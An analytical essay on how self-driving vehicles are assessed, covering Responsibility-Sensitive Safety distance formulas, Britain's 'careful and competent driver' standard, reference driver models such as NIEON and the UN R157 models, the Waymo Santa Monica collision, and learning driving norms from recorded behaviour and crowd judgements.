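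*Performance and Safety Evaluation of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Freeway Car-Following Scenarios* (2021) covers 5,923 normal car-following scenarios from the same Shanghai study and 223 safety-critical ones. The related *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* (2025) describes the original RSS strategy as overly conservative and tests a modified distance. One modification concerns the maximum acceleration in the formula. This seems the right place to reduce the margin, because an ADS can measure its own acceleration and does not have to assume the worst case. In the worked example with braking at 4 m/s², assuming a steady speed during the response time cuts the gap from 25.7 to 21.6 metres.

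Longer gaps reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. Ahn and Kim (2022), in *Assessment of the RSS Model Suitability using Graph Neural Network*, report that most simulation studies had found RSS safe but bad for traffic flow. If every car in a lane is 4.5 metres long and keeps exactly the safe distance at 15 m/s, the lane carries about 1,800 cars an hour with the longer gap from the worked example and 2,800 with the shorter one.

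Human drivers are also likely to move into a long gap. If one cuts in too close to the ADS, that driver is at fault under RSS, but the ADS still has to fall back and rebuild its gap, which another driver can then enter. Shorter gaps would reduce the problem but give less protection against hard braking. *ScenePilot* (2026) defends the caution of RSS as desirable for cars on real roads, but to generate difficult test scenes it replaces the RSS distances with shorter ones based on the vehicles' physical limits.

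### Grip, slopes and sensor error

Koopman and colleagues, whose work Intel funded while it owned Mobileye, found a gap in the formula. The original proof assumes that the leader can brake harder than the follower. Suppose instead that a car at 25 m/s comes up behind a lorry at 15 m/s. The car brakes at 8 m/s² and the lorry at 3 m/s², with the response time and acceleration unchanged. The formula requires 17.5 metres, because from that distance the car would come to rest behind the lorry. But the car needs about 21 metres to avoid hitting the lorry while both are still moving. Koopman and colleagues added a second calculation for such cases.

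The larger difficulty is that nobody knows the braking values precisely. Downhill slopes, worn brakes and cold tyres all weaken braking, and a car in a tight bend uses some of its tyres' grip to turn, leaving less for braking. Two cars on the same snowy road can brake very differently if the leader's wheels are in the cleared tracks and the follower's are on ice beside them. Koopman and colleagues calculated safe distances for two cars at 25 m/s (56 mph), with braking measured in g (1 g is 9.8 m/s²).

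| Follower's braking | Leader brakes at up to 0.3 g | Leader brakes at 0.7 to 1.0 g |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.1 g (ice) | 621.0 m | 695.3 m |
| 0.4 to 0.5 g | 5.2 m | 70.3 m |
| 0.6 to 1.0 g | 2.2 m | 40.5 m |

The worst combination Koopman and colleagues considered needs 727 metres. A car that always kept this distance would be safe but nearly useless, so they proposed dividing the ODD into many small pieces, called micro-ODDs. One might be flat, dry road and another an icy hill. Engineers can prove that the car is safe within each micro-ODD using only the worst values for that piece, and the ADS switches between them as conditions change. The uncertainty is then whether the ADS has picked the right one. If it mistakes ice for dry tarmac, the proof it relies on doesn't apply to the road it is on. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty but consider it easier to manage in that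 form.

Sensor error creates a similar problem, because a run of bad readings is always possible, however unlikely. *Perceptual Risk-Aware Adaptive Responsibility Sensitive Safety for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Wu and colleagues) criticises RSS for ignoring such risks and for not adapting its parameters to the scene.

*VLM-CASE* (2026) makes two changes to the following distance in response to such problems. It limits the follower's assumed braking to what the road's reported grip allows. If the coefficient of friction is 0.3, as it might be on snow, the car can brake at no more than about 2.9 m/s², and the gap in the worked example grows to 37 metres. The second change adds a margin for poor visibility:

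margin = (d + k × v) × (1 − o)^α

In this formula, v is the car's speed and o measures how well it can see ahead. When visibility is perfect, o is 1 and the margin is zero. Somebody must also choose the parameters d, k and α, with α between 0 and 1. A vision-language model, which interprets images as well as text, helps adapt the envelope to the scene, so whether the gap is adequate depends on the accuracy of the reported road conditions.

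### Passing the van

RSS has a separate formula for two vehicles approaching each other in one lane. It adds the distances each vehicle needs to respond and stop. Suppose the ADS passes the stopped van at 15 mph while a car approaches at 60 mph. Both take 0.5 seconds to respond and may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time. The ADS then brakes at 4 m/s² and the other car at 3 m/s², because RSS requires harder braking from the vehicle on the wrong side of the road. The safe distance is about 154 metres.

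If the ADS pulls out when the other car is 160 metres away, the situation is not yet dangerous. It becomes dangerous a fifth of a second later, and the proper response is then for both cars to brake to a halt. The ADS stops beside the van on the wrong side of the road, where RSS allows it only to back away. The guarantee has held because the cars have not collided, but no careful driver would have pulled out.

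Goal-aware RSS extends RSS to manoeuvres in which the car must reach a goal as well as avoid collisions. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) gives the example of a car that has to change lanes and stop at a particular place on the hard shoulder. Engineers split the manoeuvre into steps and work backwards from the goal, finding what must be true at the start of each step for the rest to succeed. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) notes that each driving scenario needs its own RSS rule, so covering many scenarios takes many derivations.

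When passing the van, the ADS should aim to be back in its lane before the gap to the oncoming car falls below 154 metres. The two cars close by 150 metres during the pass, as they did for the human driver in the blocked-lane case, so the ADS needs about 304 metres of clear road when it starts. The 154 metres is the safety margin that the human driver had to judge, calculated from these parameters. It rises to 218 metres if the other driver brakes at only 2 m/s².

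If a bend hides everything beyond 100 metres, the ADS may pass only if it can assume that nothing round the bend is travelling faster than about 20 mph. That assumption is unreasonable on a 60 mph road. Passing more slowly would not help, because the ADS would spend longer in the oncoming lane. It would have to wait or find a better view.

None of these calculations includes the painted line, so the ADS needs the same 304 metres whether the line is solid, broken or missing. The formulas also give the same result for a parked van and the last car in a queue, since both have a speed of zero. An ADS that waits behind the van indefinitely still complies with RSS, because the proper response limits how a car may move but never requires it to set off. The British exception allows crossing the line if it is safe and necessary, but the envelope addresses only safety. Under the Dutch rule that Prakken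 discusses, the manoeuvre would remain illegal even with a kilometre of empty road ahead.

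## Using a careful human driver as the yardstick

A safety envelope can show that an ADS has room to pass the van, but a good driver might still wait. In cases of careless or dangerous driving, British courts compare the defendant with a careful and competent driver. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA) explained in its 2025 evidence to the government that this driver is better than average, because many competent people do not always take enough care. A regulator can therefore ask whether an ADS meets this standard without converting it into formulas or distances.

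### The test in the Automated Vehicles Act

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle may drive itself on British roads without a human monitoring it only if it passes a "self-driving test". The vehicle must be designed or adapted so that one of its features can drive it autonomously, and the feature must be capable of doing this "safely and legally". The Secretary of State for Transport applies the test, with particular regard to a Statement of Safety Principles that the Act requires the government to write. The statement aims for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads to be safer with them than without them.

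The Department for Transport's draft, published in June 2026 in *Automated vehicles: statement of safety principles consultation*, sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, the lowest level compatible with the Act. The Law Commissions had earlier considered requiring a vehicle to be as safe as a human driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, or safer than the average human driver. The people they consulted agreed on little except that the vehicle should be safer than human drivers in general.

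RoSPA wanted a higher standard than careful human driving, which it called "a floor, not a ceiling", since even good drivers have lapses and a computer does not get tired. The Department replied to arguments of this kind that nobody had defined a higher standard, and that most of the behaviours people listed for it also appeared in their lists for careful and competent driving. That is a fair point, but the lack of a definition counts against the lower standard too, since the Department admits that no clear definition of careful and competent driving emerged from the evidence.

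The stronger reason for the lower standard is that it matches a draft United Nations regulation on automated driving systems, which would require safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers would have to run a safety management system, report on their vehicles in service, and present a structured, evidence-based argument that the automated driving system is free from unreasonable risk. In June 2026 the Department expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027 if the UN adopted it. A stricter British standard would impose extra requirements on firms that sell in several countries, and would probably delay the introduction of self-driving cars in Britain.

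The Department for Transport also commissioned six workshops in three places to find out what the public made of the phrase "careful and competent", and reported the results in *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026). The workshops were deliberative, so participants learned about the subject and discussed it before giving a view. They gave the benchmark moderate support, and more once they understood that it was a higher standard than average driving. They often found the phrase ambiguous. When they tried to explain it, they talked about what a driver does, such as anticipating hazards or choosing a suitable speed, and hardly ever about crash rates. One suggestion, which other participants liked, was to use the advanced driving exam.

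### Ten principles and no target

The draft statement follows the public in describing behaviour. Under its ten principles, self-driving vehicles should:

1. use the road in accordance with traffic laws and the Highway Code
2. maintain control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively
4. adapt to road and weather conditions
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for everybody
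7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision
8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design
10. take account of the territory where they operate.

Some people had asked for a numerical target instead, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The Department gave several reasons for refusing. British fleets are too small to produce statistically meaningful results soon. Safety varies between types of road, and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions reliably, so a fair local comparison is hard to make. The Secretary of State must also decide before the vehicles are on the road, when they have no collision record.

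RoSPA cites estimates that a typical driver has a serious or fatal collision roughly once every one to two million miles. If careful drivers have one every two million, a fleet would need to cover about six million miles without a serious or fatal collision before we could be 95% confident that its rate was no higher. A pilot with 20 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take six years to cover that distance, and by then the developer would have replaced the software many times.

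Larger fleets can produce such figures. The Department cites a report by Waymo, the American robotaxi company, of 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. It treats this as evidence that Waymo's cars do better than average drivers, who include drunk and distracted ones, but warns that the result concerns one operator outside Britain. A crash rate is also a poor guide to whether a car should have mounted a particular kerb.

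### Obeying the law and responding to context

Principle 1 includes complying with speed limits, signs and road markings, with no stated exceptions. Principle 3 includes taking "safe, timely and contextually appropriate action to avoid or minimise harm". The two usually agree, but they conflict when a car could avoid a child only by swerving onto an English pavement, because the 1835 Act has no exception for emergencies. Making way for an ambulance also involves principle 8, because the emergency services may need the car to go where the Highway Code advises against going.

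The draft presents its ten principles as considerations for the Secretary of State without ranking them, so a minister could authorise a vehicle that occasionally breaks a rule for a good reason. But the Act requires the vehicle to be capable of driving "safely and legally", and a minister may hesitate to approve software that breaks the law by design. A developer cannot tell from the draft whether such a vehicle would be authorised.

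California's regulation addresses the conflict explicitly by requiring manufacturers to certify that their vehicles are designed to obey the traffic code "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of occupants or other road users. *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Waymo researchers, approves of the provision because it puts safety first when rules conflict with each other or with safety. Similar wording in principle 1 would cover the swerve onto the pavement, but it would not obviously cover passing a stopped van, which saves time and usually adds a little risk. Passing the van would therefore still depend on Britain's written exception.

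Principle 10 makes tacit exceptions harder to recognise. It calls for comparisons with human drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who "follow traffic rules". This sensibly excludes drunk drivers and habitual speeders. Read literally, it also excludes careful drivers who put two wheels on the kerb to let an ambulance through, even though developers would want to study those drivers in particular.

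In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, Lightwood (2026) told Parliament that the consultation would run until September and that the government planned to lay the final statement before Parliament in 2027. He added that ministers might also use the principles when considering investigations and sanctions.

### Simulating a careful driver

An engineer can calculate the benchmark by building a reference driver model, a simulated human whose response to a hazard can be compared with that of the ADS. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, interprets "careful" as noticing risk in time and "competent" as handling the vehicle very well once the situation is critical. It also warns that a model can be too careful, since an ADS held to that standard would hardly make any progress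 on the road.

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping systems on motorways, contains two models of a careful human driver. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, a European Commission publication, explains that these models separate preventable crashes from unpreventable ones. Engineers simulate a scenario with the model driving. If the model avoids the crash, a careful human could have avoided it and the ADS should too, but the ADS is not expected to avoid a crash that the model can't.

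Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, set out how both models work when another car cuts in from the next lane. The first, the "competent and careful" driver model, follows fixed steps:

1. It ignores the other car until that car strays more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.
2. It takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk.
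3. It takes another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
4. It brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds, and otherwise waits until it is.
5. Its braking rises over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s² and stays there.

If the modelled driver is travelling at 30 m/s (67 mph) when a car doing 20 m/s starts to move across, the gap closes by 10 metres every second. It shrinks by 11.5 metres during the 1.15 seconds of perception and delay, then by about 9.5 metres more while the driver brakes to the other car's speed. The crash is therefore preventable if the gap was at least 21 metres when the other car left the middle of its lane. If the regulation had set the braking delay at 0.5 seconds, the threshold would be 18.5 metres, and an ADS's crash with a car that cut in at 20 metres would count as preventable. The regulation does not give the reasons for its values, though the Japanese manufacturers'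 association that developed the model has published some background to them.

The second model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, adjusts its braking to the level of risk instead of reacting at a single point. It predicts the paths of both cars, checks the sideways and lengthways gaps, and calculates two scores between 0 and 1. The first score measures how far the situation has departed from defensive driving, and the second measures how close a crash is. While the second score is zero, braking rises in proportion to the first, up to a comfortable 4 m/s², so a first score of 0.5 produces gentle braking of 2 m/s². Once the second score is above zero, braking can reach 6 m/s².

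### Checking the models against people

Olleja and colleagues tested both models on events from an American study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers' everyday driving for up to three years. They used 38 near-crashes in which a slower car cut in abruptly and the volunteer had to brake. For each one, they reconstructed both cars' movements from video and other recorded data, removed the volunteer's braking, and kept the volunteer's car at a constant speed until the model took over. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

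| | First model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the human | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later than the human | 27 | 10 |
| Never braked | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference from the human | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

The volunteers had avoided all 38 crashes. The first model crashed in three of the 24 cases where no response would have meant a crash, or 13%, and in all three the other car was moving sideways fairly fast. The model's steps are fixed, so a faster car gets further over the line before the model can brake. Suppose the other car starts in the middle of its lane, with 0.85 metres between its side and the line. If it drifts across at 0.5 metres per second, the model can brake when the car is about 10 centimetres over the line. At 1.5 metres per second, the car is 1.25 metres over before the model can brake. Humans react to the urgency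 of a swerve, which neither model measures directly.

The Fuzzy Safety Model may have the opposite fault. It braked more than 2 seconds before the human in five events, and in one it braked for a car two lanes away. Earlier research on everyday German motorway traffic found that it often braked for cars that never crossed the lane line.

The evidence against the first model is more convincing, because that model crashed where ordinary attentive people did not. It is harder to show that the second model is too careful. The American study identified near-crashes partly by signs such as hard braking, so the sample probably leaves out drivers who slowed early because they saw that a car in the next lane was about to catch up with a lorry. The volunteers in the sample were attentive, because Olleja and colleagues excluded events involving distraction, but some may have been less careful than the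 legal benchmark. The sample also excludes drivers who swerved, because the models can only brake.

A poor model of a careful driver can make a regulator too lenient or too strict. If the model reacts too late, the regulator will excuse an ADS for crashes that people avoid. If the model brakes whenever a car in the next lane drifts slightly, it may be well clear by the time that car cuts in, and the ADS then fails for a crash that few people could have prevented. Olleja and colleagues concluded that regulators need better models, validated against both near-crashes and crashes.

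### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo calls its own reference model NIEON. Waymo's *Introducing Drivership* (2025) defines it as the collision avoidance expected from a "Non-Impaired human driver with their Eyes ON the conflict". According to slides by Victor, a Waymo researcher, the simulated driver is always looking at the danger and responds after a delay that Waymo fitted to recordings of unimpaired people with their eyes on the road. The driver then gets three attempts, of which Waymo counts the best: braking only, braking and steering left, and braking and steering right. The model is demanding in those respects, since no human has perfect attention or three attempts.

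Waymo compared NIEON, its model of a careful human driver, with its own software in reconstructions of fatal crashes. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) reports that in 16 simulations where a conflict arose, NIEON prevented ten of the crashes (62.5%). Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) add in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* that it made another five less severe. They estimate that NIEON removed 84% of the risk of serious injury and Waymo's software removed 93%. These are the company's own results from a small set of simulations. The comparison also starts only once there is a conflict, so it leaves out what the software may do best, which is to avoid conflicts in the first place. In an earlier study, Waymo had found that its software prevented more than half of the avoidable fatal crashes without an urgent manoeuvre, for instance by slowing early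 for a car turning across its path. For the same reason, the comparison does not penalise a car that should have slowed early and did not.

This limitation mattered in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo taxi with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near her school at about 8.30 am. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo claims that this difference is "a demonstration of the material safety benefit" of its software.

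The National Transportation Safety Board published a fuller account in March, in a preliminary summary titled *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). According to the summary, the girl got out of the last of five cars queuing towards a stop sign, went round the front of the car and crossed quickly behind a large SUV. The taxi was coming the other way in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone. The girl reported minor injuries.

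If the taxi had been doing 15 mph instead of 17 and had braked equally hard from the same place, it would have stopped before reaching her. Energy rises with the square of speed, so braking that slows a car from 17 to 6 mph would stop one doing 15.9 mph (17² − 6² = 253, and the square root of 253 is 15.9). By the same arithmetic, Waymo's modelled human, who loses only 3 mph before the impact, would have stopped from 9 mph. But Waymo put that human "in this same situation", presumably already doing 17 mph, so the comparison leaves out any difference in approach speed.

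The regulator asked about the period before the girl appeared. In NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into whether the taxi "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children about. It mentions a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. (It also describes the SUV as double-parked, whereas the NTSB puts it in a queue. Investigators with video can evidently disagree about the distinction that an ADS has to draw behind a stopped van.)

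Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, argues that a child stepping out from between cars at drop-off time is an ordinary event that a careful driver would already have adjusted for. He considers models like NIEON useful but too narrow to show that a driver was not negligent. He told Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful driver might even have taken another route, and that older drivers have much better safety records than young ones despite slower reflexes. The taxi's speed of 17 mph was well below the limit, which counts in Waymo's favour, but it had just turned at a stop sign and may still have been speeding up, so its speed alone does not show whether it was driving cautiously. Whatever the investigators conclude about the taxi, Koopman is right that the model is too narrow to rule out negligence.

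In June, Waymo (2026) announced ReD (for Reference Driver), a newer model developed with Delft University of Technology. NIEON mainly models when a person reacts, while ReD also models how that person updates her beliefs about what others will do, copes with uncertainty and chooses a manoeuvre. ReD uses active inference, a theory from neuroscience that here treats driving as an effort to minimise surprise. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), the preprint behind ReD, describes a simulated driver who responds to looming (the way an approaching object grows in her view) and accumulates evidence before acting. The researchers tested this simulated driver in three very different scenarios.

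Waymo says that ReD can also show how a competent driver avoids getting into a conflict. If so, it would largely answer Koopman's objection. Engineers would still have to choose the probability, for the simulated driver, that a child will run out from a queue of cars beside a school, and the simulated driver's approach speed would depend heavily on that probability.

### Marking the whole drive

In the blocked-lane case, the two UN models would stop behind the van and stay there, because they cannot steer. NIEON can steer, but only to escape a collision. If the ADS pulled out and a car came round the bend, any of these models might help to judge how well the ADS braked, but not whether it should have pulled out. When a car edges into a crowd, the models can be used to test whether it would stop for a pedestrian who stood still, but they cannot detect that the crowd has gathered round somebody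 lying in the road. In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) criticise simulated testing more generally for focusing on avoiding collisions and lacking a way to evaluate good driving as a whole.

Driving examiners evaluate driving as a whole. The British agency that runs driving tests has worked with the Vehicle Certification Agency, which approves vehicle types, to adapt its examiners' assessment framework into a set of competencies for self-driving vehicles. Officials will use them first for firms that want to run commercial pilots, and the Department for Transport expects them to support full authorisation later. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering something similar for lane keeping systems. It defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for Dutch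 driving examiners, and compares the vehicle's driving with several standards written for people. This benchmark is much more demanding than an ordinary driving licence, and unlike "careful and competent" alone, it refers to people an assessor can observe.

An examiner can take account of behaviour that a collision model leaves out, such as waiting ten minutes behind an empty van or passing far too close to its door. But a driving test is a small sample. A human candidate drives for less than an hour, and the examiner relies on the candidate's common sense to carry over to unfamiliar streets. An ADS that deals sensibly with one van may fail with the next because that van has a ladder on its roof. Assessors would need many more drives, probably including simulated ones, and would have to repeat some of them after each significant change to the software. They would also have to agree on how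 long is too long to wait.

Fraade-Blanar and colleagues tried to say what such assessors should look for. They found many lists of the qualities of a good driver, such as being courteous, assertive, predictable and fuel-efficient, but no agreement about which matter most. One international standard calls for automated vehicles to show "respect and kindness", which they thought laudable but of little practical help. Their proposal, Drivership, defines good driving by what road users expect of one another, including where safety is not at stake. It distinguishes empirical expectations, about what people believe drivers will do; normative expectations, about what people believe drivers ought to do; and furtherance expectations, about what drivers could do to improve the roads over time. Under this proposal, good driving consists mainly of meeting the normative expectations, within the limits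 of technology and physics.

The paper on drivership begins with the death of Henry Bliss, the first person killed by a car in the United States. In 1899, a car hit him as he was getting off a New York streetcar. A parked truck had forced the car's driver to pass unusually close to the streetcar. The city had no traffic code until 1903, so the driver broke no traffic law, and he was acquitted of manslaughter. He could still have anticipated that passengers would step down, and slowed before entering the gap. The concept of drivership gives an assessor a reason to ask whether he should have, but it does not specify how slowly he should have gone.

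The distinction between what people expect and what they approve of helps with the stopped van. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that Waymo's cars will now cross a double line to get round a stopped delivery truck, as a human would. Most drivers expect this of each other, and most probably approve. The same article includes a second-hand story of a Waymo that slowed at a junction without quite stopping. Plenty of Californians do that too, but far fewer would approve of it. A developer who wants to copy the first habit but not the second has to find out whether people approve of each.

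## Learning acceptable behaviour from human choices

A developer can record how people drive, and can also run experiments in which people watch somebody else drive and say what they approve of. Many drivers do things they would criticise in a stranger, so a car trained on the recordings may behave differently from one trained on the judgements.

### Learning from what drivers do

Imitation learning is the most direct way to use recordings of human driving. Engineers adjust a neural network until, given the sensor data from a recorded drive, it produces roughly the path that the human driver took. Engineers call a system end-to-end if one network does everything from sensor data to trajectory.

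The network learns what drivers did without learning why. If most of them went round stopped vans, it will tend to do the same, and it may also go round the last car in a queue, which looks similar. Recordings also contain little bad driving to learn from. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) therefore generated some by having a simulator continue 15,000 one-second scenes from a public dataset in various random ways. Some of the results contained collisions, wrong-way driving or cars stopping abnormally, and the paper used them to train a program that penalises such behaviour.

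Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the weights behind the driving. It assumes that drivers choose between trajectories using something like a planner's weighted sum, and works backwards from their choices. Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to rush-hour traffic on an American highway. They gave each trajectory a reward, which is a weighted sum of features such as speed, discomfort, closeness to other vehicles and how hard those vehicles have to brake. Drivers in this model usually choose a trajectory with a high reward, but not always:

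probability of a trajectory = e^(its reward) / (sum of e^(reward) over all the candidates)

The software finds the weights in four steps:

1. It takes five seconds of real driving and generates alternatives from the same starting point, such as going faster or changing lane.
2. It uses the current weights to calculate the probability of each alternative.
3. It compares the real trajectory's features with the average for the alternatives, counting the probable ones more heavily.
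4. It adjusts the weights to shrink the difference, and repeats from the second step.

If the real driver went faster than the average alternative, for example, the weight on speed rises.

Huang and colleagues tested their model on 100 drivers, using stretches of driving kept out of training. With personal weights for each driver, the closest of the model's three most likely trajectories ended an average of 2.1 metres from the driver's actual position after five seconds. The error was 2.7 metres with one set of weights for everybody, and 5.0 metres when the software assumed constant velocity. Removing the feature that accounts for making others brake raised the shared model's error to 3.4 metres, which suggests that drivers try not to inconvenience each other.

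Because drivers differ, a developer who wants one set of weights has to decide whose to use. There is no obvious reason why a fleet should drive like the average commuter on one highway between 7.50 and 8.05 in the morning. Huang and colleagues also set the weight on collisions by hand, at −10, because this gave more accurate results than learning it. Drivers hardly ever crash, so recordings contain very little information about how strongly they want to avoid crashing.

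The blocked-lane case has a similar difficulty. The 44-second threshold in the invented formula combines 4 seconds for delay, 30 for crossing the line and 10 for collision risk. An engineer who has only recordings of drivers passing at about that threshold can infer that the line and the risk together bother them as much as 40 seconds of delay. She can't tell how much of that comes from the line unless she also has recordings of drivers passing vans on similar roads with a broken line.

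The weights drivers give to safety and progress also seem to change with the situation. *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving* (Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki, 2023) studies 4,396 encounters filmed by drone at a junction, a roundabout and a pedestrian crossing. For each encounter, it works out which weights would make the driver's choice the best available. In its example, a driver can turn or wait while another vehicle speeds up. Waiting scores 0.5 for safety and 0.1 for progress, and turning scores −0.9 and 1. If the two weights add up to 1 and the driver waits, the weight on safety must be at least 0.39.

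Any weight from 0.39 to 1 explains that choice equally well. The researchers' method picks the weight that gives the chosen action the highest score, which here is 1. They found that the estimated weights were mostly near the two extremes, and concluded that drivers tend to concentrate on either safety or progress. The method probably caused some of this bunching, since it tends to pick extreme weights.

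Sarkar and colleagues also found that the weights differed significantly between faster and slower drivers in 72% of comparisons. Where they differed, faster drivers put less weight on safety. In a second model, a driver considers only safety until a manoeuvre is safe enough, and then considers only progress. The threshold for "safe enough" differed with speed in only 42% of comparisons. This model predicted drivers better at the pedestrian crossing, while the weighted sum did better at the junction and the roundabout. Both did better than a model that always waited for everyone else. A developer who copies one set of weights from all the recordings therefore averages over situations in which the same people drove differently.

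### Two Tesla cases

Even a perfect model of drivers' habits would not show which are acceptable. Rolling slowly through a stop sign, for example, is very common but plainly illegal.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving software requires human supervision, so it is not an ADS in the sense used here. Some versions let the car roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, had a good view, and was on a road with a speed limit of 30 mph or less. In early 2022, after discussions with the US regulator NHTSA, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars and disabled the feature with a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes that the feature had caused.

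Tesla had written down an unwritten exception that human drivers make, with sensible conditions close to what a person checks before rolling through a stop sign. Police officers let many such drivers go, but the regulator would not accept the habit as a policy for a whole fleet because failing to stop can increase the risk of a crash. The recall shows that a developer can't count on a regulator accepting a habit because it is common, though it doesn't show that rolling stops under those conditions were dangerous.

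In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas, after 58 reports of traffic violations under the same software. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. By December, the regulator had identified about 80 alleged violations and was asking Tesla for records. Many of the reports concern cars that went through red lights, which few drivers would defend, so these look more like mistakes than copied habits. Others concern cars that crossed double yellow lines, and somebody has to look at the scene to tell whether the software drifted or went round an obstruction for a good reason.

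### Asking people to judge

In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) asked people to do that to find out whether a rulebook written by experts would match ordinary drivers' judgement. Most of the researchers worked at the self-driving car company Motional.

The study used 92 traffic scenarios, some built by hand and others selected from a traffic simulator's output. Each had several possible trajectories for the car, 576 in all, shown as animated videos. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, annotators watched the car go through the same scenario in two ways and picked the more reasonable one. Sixty-five annotators compared 1,682 pairs, giving 40,560 judgements, or about 24 per pair. They had to have driven more than 20,000 miles in North America and passed a test of easy comparisons. These requirements screened out careless annotators, but also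 excluded people who only walk or cycle.

More than nine in ten annotators agreed on 763 of the pairs (45%). On another 180 (11%), they split 60–40 or closer. To get one answer per pair, Helou and colleagues gave each trajectory a score, using a standard formula:

probability that people prefer x to y = e^(score of x) / (e^(score of x) + e^(score of y))

They chose the scores that best fitted all the judgements, and treated the trajectory with the higher score as the crowd's choice.

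The experts had written their rulebook of 14 rules without seeing the judgements. It could not compare 118 of the pairs, mostly because it did not rank clearance on the left against clearance on the right. The annotators often had a preference in these cases. In one such pair, 11 out of 14 preferred the car to pass closer to a vehicle on its right and leave more room on its left. On the pairs it could compare, the rulebook agreed with the crowd 78.9% of the time, not far below the median annotator's 84.1%.

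However, the trajectory an annotator picks as more reasonable may still be unacceptable, because an annotator who sees two bad ways of passing a van has to pick one. The cars in the videos broke four rules on average, and only about 4% of the trajectories broke none. The animations also made speed and comfort hard to judge and did not always show whether the car had hit something. They included no stop signs or traffic lights, so the dataset can't settle the argument about rolling stops.

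### One ranking or many

In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) used the same judgements to test a larger rulebook. Its 19 rules could go in more than 10³⁵ orders, so the team sorted them into seven groups and ranked the groups.

| Default rank | Group | Purpose of its rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety-critical | Protect road users directly |
| 2 | Road compliance | Keep the car to the layout of the road |
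| 3 | Safety-enhancing | Make traffic safer and smoother where there is no immediate danger |
| 4 | Social interpretability | Make the car predictable to others |
| 5 | Precautionary | Reduce risks that may arise later |
| Lowest | Progress | Reach the destination |
| Lowest | Passenger comfort | Give a smooth ride |

They compared this ranking with Motional's rulebook and with two models trained on the crowd's judgements. For pairs the rulebook could not compare, they supplemented it with a small decision tree. One of the trained models was a logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the rule violations. The other was a random forest, which is hard to interpret because it combines the votes of many decision trees.

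| Method | Agreement with the crowd |
|---|---|
| Motional's rulebook with a decision tree | 78.4% (± 2.8) |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% (± 2.5) |
| Default ranking of groups | 80.9% (± 1.8) |
| Default ranking with tuned thresholds | 81.8% (± 2.0) |
| Random forest | 82.3% (± 2.4) |
| A separate ranking for each scenario | 86.0% |

The first five results are too close, given their margins of error, to show which method is best. This supports the case for a rulebook the public can read, because the random forest is hardly more accurate and much harder to explain.

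Chang and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to differences between people, noting that the median annotator matched the crowd only about 84% of the time. That figure is a useful comparison but not an upper limit, because half of the annotators agreed with the crowd more often than that, as did the rankings tuned to each scenario.

To tune those rankings, Chang and colleagues kept the safety-critical group on top and looked for the order of the next four groups that best matched the crowd. There are 24 possible orders and only about 18 pairs per scenario. The default order is one of the 24, so the tuned ranking could not match the crowd less well than the default did. The gain of five percentage points is about 84 pairs, or less than one per scenario, and they do not describe testing the tuned rankings on held-out judgements. They conclude that people's preferences depend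 on context, which is very plausible, but these results are weak evidence for it.

In a more persuasive example, several pedestrians walk up close to the car. The default ranking puts clearance above predictability, so the car makes an evasive move, such as a lane change. Most annotators wanted the car to hold its course, since the pedestrians had caused the problem. The tuned ranking for that scenario puts predictability higher.

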